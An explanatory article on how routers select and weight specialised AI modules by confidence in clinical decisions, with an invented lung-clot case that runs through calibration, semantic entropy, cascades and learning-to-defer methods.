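# Routing and weighting specialised AI modules by confidence in high-stakes decisions

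## What does it mean to route a decision among AI modules?

Some decision systems consist of several AI components, called modules (often "experts" or "tools" in the literature). A hospital system may use a language model for the doctors' notes, an image model for the scans, a store of medical facts and a list of safety rules, all for the same patient. The router, or gate, is the part of the system that selects which modules to use on a case and sets how much each one counts.

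The router has to decide before anyone knows which module is right. It relies mostly on confidence scores, which estimate how likely each module's answer is to be correct. Designers may add a risk prediction, which estimates how likely or how severe harm would be in that case. A confidence score doesn't measure how much harm an error would do, so it can be high even for a patient for whom an error would be fatal.

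### What the modules do

A language model takes in text and returns text, along with a number for how sure it is if asked. It can handle notes in almost any wording, on almost any complaint, but it is weak at exact work on tables. *Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) warns that a language model often makes up the figure when a user asks for the average healing rate of a group of diabetic patients. In the paper's wound-care system, the model therefore writes a short program to calculate the figure.

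A knowledge graph is a network of recorded facts, such as which diseases cause which symptoms. Given two concepts, it returns the chains of facts that link them. *MedCoRAG* (2026), a system for diagnosing liver disease, looks up chains of at most three steps from a patient's abnormal finding to a candidate diagnosis. Such chains are attractive because a doctor can check every link. But a graph can't return a link that nobody recorded, so its coverage, the share of cases for which a module can give any output, may be low. A chain of facts is also not a probability, so somebody has to fit a score to it.

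A rules engine takes in coded facts or keywords and always returns the same result for the same input. In the system that Quadri and colleagues built, the word "crepitus" (a crackling from gas under the skin) puts a wound in the critical class, and "pus" puts it in the high-risk class. Because these results are fixed, an auditor can go through the whole table of rules in an afternoon. But the rules are brittle, since a bare keyword match treats "no pus" the same as "pus".

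An image model takes in a scan and returns a probability for each finding it was built to detect. It does one narrow job, often very well. *External validation of a top-ranked model from the RSNA pulmonary embolism detection* (Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues, 2026) tested a lung-clot detector on the CT scans of 1,038 patients at a Dresden hospital. The model flagged 80% of the patients who had a clot and cleared 97% of those who did not. It found all 136 clots in the central arteries but missed 45 of the 72 that lay only in the smallest branches. In one false alarm, it mistook a chest drain for a clot.

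### Five ways to combine them

*Selection* means using one module's answer and ignoring the others. *The Large Cancer Assistant (LCA)* (2026) specifies a switch that roughly fits this definition. It activates the protocol for a type of cancer when a calibrated confidence score passes a threshold, but it can activate several protocols at once. The proof of concept does not include the switch.

*Weighting* means combining the answers of several modules, each with its own weight. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this for heart patients in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*. They give each specialist model more weight the more confident it is, and less weight the more its finding disagrees with the other models' findings.

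In a *cascade*, the system asks modules in a fixed order and stops when one is confident enough. *Large Decision Models* (2026) keeps a quick answer if the model's best option is well ahead of its second best, and otherwise passes the question to a slower reasoning model. It sets the threshold so that 30% of the validation questions go to the slower model. Doctors used cascades long before AI. For a suspected lung clot, they first calculate a score from the history and examination, then order a D-dimer blood test unless the score is already high, and order a CT scan only if they still haven't ruled out a clot.

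In *referral*, the system passes the case to a human instead of answering it. The heart system of Wang and colleagues refers a case when its uncertainty score exceeds a preset level. The score combines low confidence, disagreement among the specialists and incoherent reasoning steps. For a whole system, coverage also means the share of cases that the system answers without referral.

A *veto* is a rule that forbids an action whatever the other modules return. In the wound-care system of Quadri and colleagues, a filter scans the finished text for hazardous phrases, such as unauthorised dosage instructions, and replaces them with a safety alert. The filter does not use confidence scores, so it replaces a forbidden dose whether the language model is 51% or 99% sure of it.

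Working systems mix these. Wang and colleagues' system weights its specialists and then refers the doubtful cases.

### Where the idea comes from

The standard reference is Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. Their system consists of several small neural networks, the experts, and one more network, the gate, which computes a raw score $x_i$ for each expert $i$ on each case. A function now called the softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the weights can then blend the experts' outputs $o_i$ into a single output $y$:

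$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_i p_i\, o_i$$

With two experts, a lead of 2 in raw score gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

The weighted sum was not new. Earlier systems had already blended outputs this way, and Jacobs and colleagues saw a drawback in training on the error of the blend. Each expert then learns to cancel whatever error the others leave behind, so many experts end up involved in every case. Their remedy was to compare each expert's output with the right answer separately, and to weight those separate errors by the gate:

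$$E = \sum_i p_i\, \lVert d - o_i \rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the desired output. An expert that does better than the weighted average on a case gains weight there, and one that does worse loses it, so the experts drift apart and specialise. (For the published runs the researchers used a logarithmic variant that worked better.) On a task of telling four vowels apart, the mixture was no more accurate than a single network, at 90% on new speakers, but it needed only about half as many passes through the training data. To score the answers they still averaged the experts' class probabilities by the gate's weights.

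Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found that after training the gate nearly always gave one expert a weight near 1, so in practice the weighted average was close to selecting a single expert. In one run, the experts received only the sound frequencies of ten vowels, while the gate received the kind of speaker (man, woman or child) and that speaker's vocal range. The mixture misclassified 6.2% of vowels from new speakers, against 16.1% for a single network that had all the same information. A router can therefore be useful by using information about the speaker to choose which expert classifies the vowel.

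The phrase "mixture of experts" now mostly refers to a type of layer inside large language models. Li (2026) points out in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* that such a layer keeps the gate, the experts and the weighted combination. Its purpose, however, is to save computation. The layer routes tokens, which are fragments of text about the size of a short word. For each token, the gate computes softmax weights over all the experts, keeps the few with the highest weights and adds up only their outputs. Kimi K2, one of the models Li surveys, has 384 such experts and uses 8 per token, so about 33 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters are active at a time.

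These experts are not specialists in the everyday sense. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) took the 20 text features that best predicted when the gate would choose a given expert in the open model gpt-oss-20b, and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. A true subject specialist's features would all fall into one group, and a random collection would spread over about 17. The average was 11.3. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) interprets experts somewhat differently, as performing fine-grained tasks, with some in the middle and later layers resembling domain experts, for example in legal citations. On either account, a language model has no general cardiology expert that someone could switch on.

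This also holds for models labelled as medical. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Expert-Guided Hybrid Mixture-of-Experts for Medical AI*, route mammogram features partly by where radiologists look, but the model's experts are copies of one block of an image network, and the experts and gates are trained together on a single objective.

The important difference here is joint training. When the experts and the gate are trained together on one objective, the experts produce the same kind of output and the gate learns how much weight to give each. A hospital that buys an image model from one company and a language model from another gets neither benefit, because the models produce different kinds of scores and were never trained together. Wang and colleagues had this problem with their specialist modules, which return sentences about a heart tracing and an ultrasound. They rejected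 a standard formula for multiplying the experts' probabilities together because it needs calibrated probabilities over one shared list of answers.

### A patient who may have a clot in the lung

One invented case serves as the example throughout. A patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The cause may be a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in a lung artery.

| Component | What it takes in | What it returns |
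|---|---|---|
| Language model | The doctors' notes | Probability of a clot: 0.60 |
| Knowledge graph with a fitted score | Coded symptoms, history and findings | Probability of a clot: 0.30 |
| Image model | The CT scan | Probability of a clot: 0.90 |
| Rules engine | The record of any active bleeding | No probability; forbids blood thinners during active bleeding |
| Bleeding-risk model | Age, blood pressure, kidney function and the like | Probability of a serious bleed |

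Missing a pulmonary embolism can be fatal, and so can treating a patient who does not have one. The *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Creager, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) recommends blood thinners for every patient with an acute clot and no absolute contraindication. The founding trial, in 1960, randomised 35 patients; five died without the drugs and none with them. But blood thinners cause bleeding, and the guideline reports that doctors diagnose a clot in fewer than 10% of the patients they evaluate for one, so most of these patients do not need the drugs.

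The answer depends on how the modules' outputs are combined. Selecting the image model gives a probability of 0.90, while an equal-weight average of the three probabilities gives 0.60. If the patient is bleeding, the veto rules out the drug in both cases.

These numbers are probabilities of a clot, whereas a confidence score is the probability that a module's *answer* is right. The knowledge graph's 0.30 therefore means the answer "no clot" with confidence 0.70. For this patient, its confidence is higher than that of the language model, whose answer is "clot" with confidence 0.60.

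### What makes a score good

A score is calibrated if answers given with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination, a separate property, is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores get 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

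For calibration the usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

where group $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers. Zero is perfect.

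Suppose a module gives ten answers, at only two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Five answers are right and five wrong, which makes 25 pairs of one right and one wrong. The right answer has the higher score in 16 pairs, the scores tie in 8, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 1. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80, which is good. The ECE is very poor, at 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.40, because the module's average confidence is 90% but it is right half the time. Conversely, a module that gives every answer a score of 0.5 and is right on five of ten has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so a router can't use its score to tell one case from another.

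Which defect causes harm depends on how the system uses the confidence scores. If it refers the five answers at 0.85 to a doctor and keeps the rest, accuracy on the answers it keeps rises from 50% to 80%, at a coverage of 50%. Bad calibration does no harm there, because the system only compares the module's scores with each other. But if a router compares one of those 0.85 answers with a well-calibrated 0.60 answer from another module, it picks the higher score and gets an answer of a kind that is right one time in five instead of three times in five.

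A module's calibration also depends on the population it is used on. Nearly half the patients in the Dresden test had a clot, and 96% of the image model's alarms were correct. If only one patient in ten had a clot, and the model kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 75% of its alarms would be correct. A score fitted to the Dresden patients would be too high for this lower-risk population, even with the same model and scanner.

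The bleeding-risk model probably has the weakest discrimination of the components in the running case. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Bleeding Risk in Anticoagulated Patients* reports C-statistics of about 0.59 to 0.66 for the established point scores. For a yes-or-no outcome, the C-statistic equals the AUROC. PE-SARD, a score designed for lung-clot patients, reaches 0.654 for major bleeding within 30 days, according to *Development and validation of a nomogram for predicting bleeding risk*.

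Poor ranking is harder to fix than poor calibration, because rescaling confidence scores can improve their calibration but leaves their order unchanged. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports a case of poor ranking in MedGemma, Google's medical model for text and images, which classified patches of bowel tissue and gave a confidence with each answer. Each ranking was scored by the accuracy of its top-ranked answers, averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of answers kept). Ranking by the model's own confidence scored 0.389, while ranking each patch by how often the model had been right about that tissue class on earlier images scored 0.577.

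## Where do the confidence scores come from, and can they be compared?

The language model's 0.60 for the breathless patient could come from any of three procedures. A program could read it from the model's internal probabilities, the model could write "0.6" when asked how sure it is, or the model could answer the same question five times and name a clot in three of the answers. None of these procedures directly measures how often the model is right.

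### Token probabilities

Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt asks for a plain "yes" or "no", the confidence score can be the probability of the token the model chose. The token margin is that probability minus the probability of the next most likely token. If the model assigns 0.60 to "yes", 0.35 to "no" and a total of 0.05 to all other tokens, the margin is 0.25.

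For a longer answer of $T$ tokens, one can multiply the token probabilities together, but long answers then get low scores merely for being long. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{question, earlier tokens})$$

Both versions score the wording, whereas a doctor cares about the meaning. Suppose the model gives "pulmonary embolism" a probability of 0.40, "a clot in the lung" 0.30 and "PE" 0.20. All three name the same diagnosis, which has a total probability of 0.90, but the top answer scores only 0.40. Scores can also be too high. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* (2026) points out that a model can produce text with high statistical confidence that is invalid as an explanation.

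### Stated confidence

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number uses fewer resources and works even when a supplier doesn't reveal token probabilities. But models use very little of the scale. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers to each of a large set of mathematics questions from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as the right ones.

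Some of this overconfidence comes from training. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied on-policy distillation, a common method in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". In the versions they examined, both are the same model, but the teacher also gets extra material, such as a correct solution. The student writes an answer from the question alone, and training then moves its probability for each token, including those that state its confidence, towards the teacher's. A confidence near 1.0 is reasonable for a teacher that has the solution, but the student learns to state it without seeing the solution.

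Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the teacher's chance when it also has the extra material $z$. A calibrated student would state $\mu(x)$. Training aims at $\mu_T(x,z)$ instead, and because developers choose material that helps, the target is too high on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_T(x,z)\bigr] > \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(x)\bigr]$$

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on science questions and on a test of using software tools.

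| Qwen3-8B | Science: average stated confidence | Science: share right | Tool use: average stated confidence | Tool use: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.897 | 31.0% | 0.971 | 64.7% |
| After distillation | 0.972 | 49.1% | 0.996 | 67.6% |
| After distillation with corrected confidence | 0.382 | 50.0% | 0.699 | 70.6% |

After ordinary distillation, the model stated near-certainty on the science questions but got half of them wrong. A larger model didn't help, as average stated confidence stayed close to 1 from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters in the same family.

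The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that distillation makes overconfidence worse. Stated confidence rose, but on the science questions accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank from 58.7 points to 48.1. On tool use the gap hardly changed, but discrimination got much worse, leaving the scores almost useless to a router. The chance that a right answer had a strictly higher score than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085, because nearly all the scores were clustered at the top of the scale.

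For the last row of the table, Zhang, Peng and colleagues replaced the copied number during training with the student's own success rate over repeated attempts. On tool use, this brought the student's stated confidence within a point of its accuracy. On science questions, it overcorrected, leaving the student underconfident by about 12 points.

### Declining to answer

A model can also decline to answer, which amounts to a confidence score with only two levels. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how well leading models do this with a set of 3,000 questions of factual recall in fields such as health, law and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate":

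$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

A model with a rate of 50% gives a wrong answer to half of the questions it fails to get right, and declines or only partly answers the other half.

The rate varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate at maximum effort had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis revised its questions in October, so later figures are not strictly comparable with these. In late October it measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it measured 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

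For a router, the useful quantity is the chance that an answer is right *given that the model answered*, and one can work this out roughly from the published figures. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, with 48 and 50%, gets about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus therefore answers more questions correctly, but about 93% of the answers that Carbon gives are right, against 79% for Opus. (These are trivia-like questions with short answers. Neither figure would carry over to a patient's notes.)

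### Agreement among repeated samples

Instead of asking the model how sure it is, one can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed the standard way to score the agreement. As *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes the steps, one samples several answers, uses a language-inference model to group those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If a share $p_c$ of the samples falls into meaning group $c$, then

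$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

This is the simple version, which only counts samples. Another version also uses the model's probability for each sampled answer.

Suppose the language model gets the breathless patient's notes five times, with a request for the most likely cause.

| Sample | Answer | Meaning group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Pulmonary embolism" | A |
| 2 | "A clot in the lung" | A |
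| 3 | "Pneumonia" | B |
| 4 | "Acute PE" | A |
| 5 | "Heart failure" | C |

The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing, and 1.61 if all five differed in meaning. A method that compared only the wording would give 1.61 here, because no two answers use the same words, even though three of them agree.

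According to the same clinical review, semantic entropy detected errors consistently better than token-level measures on both short questions and longer texts. It also needs no retraining. But generating five samples takes about five times as much computation as generating one, and the method catches only some errors. Farquhar and colleagues aim it at confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that sampling reveals confabulations because a model that lacks the knowledge to support an answer tends to produce incompatible answers in different samples. If the model has learned a falsehood, all five samples will repeat it, and the entropy will be 0.

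### Image models

An image classifier computes a raw score for each possible class and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which the gate in a mixture of experts also uses. With two classes, "clot" and "no clot", a lead of 2.2 in raw score gives the probability of 0.90 in the running case. The probabilities always add up to one, so a classifier with only these two classes will divide its probability between them even for a scan of the wrong part of the body.

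Segmentation models are harder to score. They outline a structure, and a program calculates a measurement from the outline. *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (Zhang, Catalano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of glaucoma screening, in which a model outlines the optic disc and the cup inside it, and the ratio of their heights helps show whether the patient has the disease. If the photograph has low contrast, the model may draw the wrong outline, but the program still returns a ratio in the same format and with the same number of decimals as a correct one.

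The reason is that the calculation uses only the outline and discards any doubt about where the outline should be. For a patient with a lung clot, doctors compare the widths of the heart's two main chambers on the CT scan, and a right-to-left ratio above about 1 suggests that the right side is under strain. If the right chamber is 42 millimetres wide and the left is 40, the ratio is 1.05. If the outline of the right chamber is 5 millimetres too narrow, the ratio is 0.93, which looks just as exact but no longer suggests strain.

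Segmentation models compute a probability for each pixel, but averaging these gives a poor confidence score for the measurement, which depends on the structure's edge. Most pixels lie well inside the structure or far outside it, where the decision is easy, and their high probabilities outweigh those of the few doubtful pixels at the edge.

### Knowledge graphs

In a knowledge graph, a link's score may reflect who supplied the link, how often it appears in the source texts, or how plausible a trained model rates it. In each case, the score applies to a general fact rather than to an individual patient. The link "pulmonary embolism causes breathlessness" deserves a score near 1, but it barely helps diagnose a breathless patient, because pneumonia and heart failure also cause breathlessness.

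To get from links to a score for a diagnosis, one can combine them into path support. A simple method multiplies the link scores $s$ along each path, and then combines the paths as if each were an independent chance of being right:

$$\text{support} = 1 - \prod_{\text{paths}} \Bigl(1 - \prod_{\text{links}} s\Bigr)$$

A path with links of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has a strength of 0.50. A second path with a strength of 0.40 raises the total support to 0.70. This total assumes that the paths are independent, but they rarely are. They may share a link, or both may draw on the same textbook. Heavily studied diseases also have more recorded paths, so their support is higher for reasons unrelated to the patient.

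Links can now also come from language models, so their source matters more. In *Increasing Reliability Of Clinical Predictions With Confidence-Weighted Multi-Source Knowledge Graphs*, Putri, Quirchmayr and Weippl (2026) built graphs from 33,541 links in the Unified Medical Language System, an expert-curated terminology, and 51,418 links generated by GPT-4. They gave each link a confidence score based on its source and frequency. A graph neural network then used these scores as weights, along with the order of events in each patient's record, to predict death and readmission in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records.

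The system reached an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) of 13.89% for death and 73.26% for readmission. A random score gets an AUPRC equal to the share of patients who have the outcome, so 13.89% could be good if few patients died, and 73.26% could be mediocre if most were readmitted. Isolating the effect of the weighting would require a comparison with the same network using equal weights. Experts judged 99.6% of the GPT-4 links they reviewed valid. If that rate held for all the links, only about 200 would be wrong, which leaves the weights very little unreliability to correct. The weights might still help by playing down links that are true but irrelevant, and Putri and colleagues report more focused explanations.

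Other graphs store past cases. *MKG-CARE* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) links past medical images to their diagnoses and symptoms. For a new image, the system retrieves the most similar past images and cuts the list off where similarity drops sharply. It then classifies each retrieved image and weights it by its similarity to the new image and by the classifier's confidence. The graph's contribution therefore depends partly on an image model's confidence, and a router that treated the graph and the image model as separate sources would count some of the same evidence twice.

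A missing link in the knowledge graph may mean that no relation exists, or only that nobody recorded one. Suppose that one in ten candidate links between a finding and a disease is true, and that the graph contains a fifth of the true links and no false ones. A link's absence from the graph then lowers the probability that it is true only from 10% to 8% (0.08 out of 0.98). If the graph contained 95% of the true links, the same absence would lower it to about 0.6%. A missing link is therefore evidence only to the extent that the graph is complete, and for rare diseases it seldom is. The knowledge graph's score of 0.30 for the patient in the running example could reflect findings that count against a clot, or just a lack of recorded paths. If the graph finds no path at all, the designer should have it return "no output" rather than zero.

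### Rules engines

A rule either fires or does not, and the same input always gives the same result. But the rule may still be medically wrong, or the input incorrect.

A rule may not fire because its condition is absent or because nobody has checked for it. In the running case, the rule forbids blood thinners if the record shows active bleeding. It will not fire if a doctor checked for bleeding and found none, or if nobody has checked. The drug may be safe in the first situation, but in the second nobody knows. A safer engine returns three values: condition met, condition checked and absent, and condition unknown.

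Designers of early medical systems already wanted something finer than yes or no. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections, gave each conclusion a certainty factor between −1 (definitely false) and 1 (definitely true). Zero meant no evidence either way, so the scale did separate silence from denial. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors $a$ and $b$, the program combined them as

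$$a + b(1 - a)$$

Two rules at 0.6 and 0.5 thus gave a combined 0.8. This is the formula for path support with two paths, and it also assumes independence. Specialists set the factors by judgement, and a rule at 0.6 had not been shown to be right 60% of the time.

### Why 0.9 from two modules can mean different things

The scores on offer for one patient do not even measure the same kind of thing.

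| Score | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model was to write these words | Other wordings of the same answer |
| Stated confidence | The number that training has made likely | Almost any difference between easy and hard cases |
| Semantic entropy | How far repeated answers differ in meaning | Errors that the model repeats every time |
| Softmax score | The lead of one class over the other listed classes | Images that fit no listed class |
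| Path support | How strongly recorded facts connect a finding to a disease | Facts that nobody recorded |
| Certainty factor | An expert's trust in a rule | Whether the expert was right |

A score of 0.9 in one row can't be directly compared with a 0.9 in another. For semantic entropy, lower values indicate higher confidence. Even scores of the same type can differ in meaning between two modules, because developers fit the modules on different patients.

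Zhang, Catalano and colleagues conclude that masks, written reports and retrieved passages have no common notion of reliability, and that no single confidence score can settle which of them to trust. Their system instead uses a separate checking model, which compares each output with the original image or question and either admits or rejects it. Their conclusion is correct for raw scores, but it doesn't rule out a common scale, because one can count how often each module is right on questions with known outcomes.

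### A common currency

The quantity that a router needs is the measured probability that a module's answer is right, given the module's score and the type of case. For module $m$, score $s$ and case type $t$:

$$q_m(s,t) = P(\text{answer of } m \text{ is right} \mid s, t) \approx \frac{k}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of past cases of type $t$ on which the module gave a score close to $s$, and $k$ is the number of those on which it was right. The raw score may be a probability, a margin or an entropy. It serves only to look up the right group of past cases.

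Suppose the hospital has kept records for emergency patients with a good-quality scan. The counts are invented.

| Module | Answer | Raw confidence | Similar past answers | Right | Measured probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Clot | 0.60 | 200 | 144 | 0.72 |
| Knowledge graph | No clot | 0.70 | 100 | 66 | 0.66 |
| Image model | Clot | 0.90 | 250 | 215 | 0.86 |

The knowledge graph ranks above the language model by raw confidence but below it by track record. The table has no row for the rules engine because its output does not indicate whether there is a clot, and its veto is not part of the comparison.

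The type of case matters because an average can hide large differences. A module that is right on 95% of 800 outpatients and 70% of 200 ward patients is right on 90% overall. A score of 0.9 for everyone would be calibrated for the whole group, but too low for outpatients and too high for ward patients. MedGemma's results on bowel tissue are evidence for using the type, because the tissue class was the better guide there. But the router can only use a type that is known before the answer. The location of a clot, which mattered a lot in the Dresden test, can't be used for routing because it is unknown until someone finds the clot.

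The main drawback of estimating confidence from similar past cases is the amount of data required. If a module was right on 18 out of 20 similar cases, the estimate is 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. Ten score bands and twenty case types give each module 200 groups, so 50 cases per group would require at least 10,000 patients with a confirmed diagnosis. Designers therefore use a few broad case types or fit a smooth curve from score to probability, a standard recalibration method. The confirmed cases can also be unrepresentative. A hospital mostly confirms whether a patient had a clot when a doctor was worried enough to order a scan, so the estimates are less reliable for patients who were not scanned.

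## How does a router pick one module for a case?

The simplest routers are rules that a programmer writes by hand. In the wound-care system of Quadri and colleagues, the router checks each typed question against three rules, in this order:

1. A question with a patient number, such as "patient 114", goes to the language model, along with that patient's latest record.
2. Any other question with a counting word, such as "how many", "average", "mean" or "total", goes to the module that calculates figures from the table of records.
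3. Any other question that refers back to an uploaded picture, such as "this wound", goes to the language model.

This router needs no training data or confidence scores, and a programmer can predict its choice for any question. But it matches words without regard to their meaning. "What does crepitus mean?" contains "mean", so rule 2 sends a vocabulary question to the statistics module. "What is the average healing rate of patient 114?" contains a patient number, so rule 1 sends arithmetic to the language model, which the designers wanted to avoid. Quadri and colleagues tried the router on representative questions but give no error rate, so it is unclear how common such mistakes are.

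A program can also learn the order of the checks from data. *MedXAI* (Urooj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 with ten yes-or-no classifiers. Five are image models, and five use clinical features such as haemorrhages. An algorithm arranges them in a decision tree, choosing at each branch the classifier that best separates the rare grades. Every patient starts with the same image model, which separates grade 0 from the rest, and later branches alternate between the two kinds of classifier. In tests on image collections left out of training, the combined system averaged 68.0% accuracy, against 61.2% for the image models alone and 63.7% for the clinical features alone. On one of the four collections, the combined system was less accurate than the clinical features alone, at 53.1% against 60.7%.

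### Chow's rule

Neither of these routers asks whether a module is sure enough to answer a particular case. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces that question to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, rejecting the case costs $c$, and the best answer has probability $p$ of being right. Answering then has an expected cost of $1-p$, so the system should answer when

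$$1 - p < c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1 - c$$

With $c = 0.2$, the system answers above 0.8 and refers everything else. For the breathless patient, the image model's 0.90 would stand, and the language model's 0.60 would go to a doctor. (The rule in this form gives every error the same cost, although missing a clot and treating a healthy patient do different harm.)

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly known, which never happens in practice. This is correct, but errors in the probabilities matter only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision when the threshold is 0.8. But if the system estimates 0.85 for an answer whose true probability is 0.75,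 it answers a case that it should have referred.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a rejected case goes to another module instead of a human. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) defines the standard version, in which the confidence score is the model's highest class probability and the last model answers regardless of its confidence. Designers like cascades because they can build them from trained models without retraining.

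Suppose the hospital runs the knowledge graph first, then the language model, then the image model, with a confidence threshold of 0.8 at each step. The graph's answer has confidence 0.70 and the language model's 0.60, so the case reaches the image model, which answers "clot" with confidence 0.90. The hospital has therefore run all three modules. At each step, the cascade used only the current module's score and did not estimate whether the next module would do better.

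### Learning to defer to several experts

Learning to defer adds that estimate. The system has one classifier of its own and several experts, which may be people or other models. The training data contain the right answer $y$ to each past case and the answer $m_j$ that each expert $j$ gave. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, derive the best possible rule, which hands case $x$ to expert $j$ when

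$$P(m_j = y \mid x) > \max_k P(y = k \mid x)$$

The left side is the chance that the expert is right on this case, and the right side is the classifier's probability for its own best answer. If several experts pass the test, the system chooses the one with the highest chance. In the running case, suppose the language model is the classifier and its best answer has a probability of 0.60. If the router estimates a 0.86 chance that the image model will be right and a 0.66 chance that the knowledge graph will be, the case goes to the image model. The router makes these estimates from the input, before calling either expert.

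The difficulty is in learning the estimates. A common method uses one softmax to give every class and every expert a share, and training raises the share of the right class and of every expert that was right. After ideal training, expert $j$'s share $t_j$ is not its chance of being right, $P_j$, but a smaller number, from which one can recover $P_j$:

$$t_j = \frac{P_j}{1 + \sum_i P_i}, \qquad P_j = \frac{t_j}{1 - \sum_i t_i}$$

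*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) gives the example of an expert who is always right and two equally likely classes. The softmax should ideally assign 1/4 to each class and 1/2 to the expert. Dividing the expert's share by the remainder then gives 0.5/0.5 = 1, the correct probability that the expert is right. But a softmax can give the expert more than half. If training leaves the expert's share at 0.6, the estimate becomes 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which is not a valid probability.

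In a simulation with photographs in ten classes, Verma and Nalisnick got estimates above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Even after they capped these at 1, the calibration error was 7.58%.

With several experts, an error in one expert's share also distorts the estimates for the others, because all the estimates have the same denominator. Suppose two experts have true chances of being correct of 0.8 and 0.5, which gives ideal shares of 0.35 and 0.22. If the first share comes out at 0.45 and the second stays at 0.22, the first expert's estimate rises to 1.35 and the second's rises from 0.5 to 0.65.

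The one-vs-all method avoids both problems by giving each expert a separate yes-or-no model of whether it will be right. Each expert has its own raw score $g_j$, and the estimate is

$$P_j \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g_j}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the other experts. In the same simulation, it brought the calibration error down to 3.01%. Verma and colleagues then tested both methods on skin lesions and galaxies, with 2 to 10 simulated experts. The softmax system was sometimes less accurate than a single classifier that never deferred, and the one-vs-all system never was. Better calibration did not always bring better accuracy, though. With 20 copies of the same expert, the softmax system had about twice the calibration error but was the more accurate of the two.

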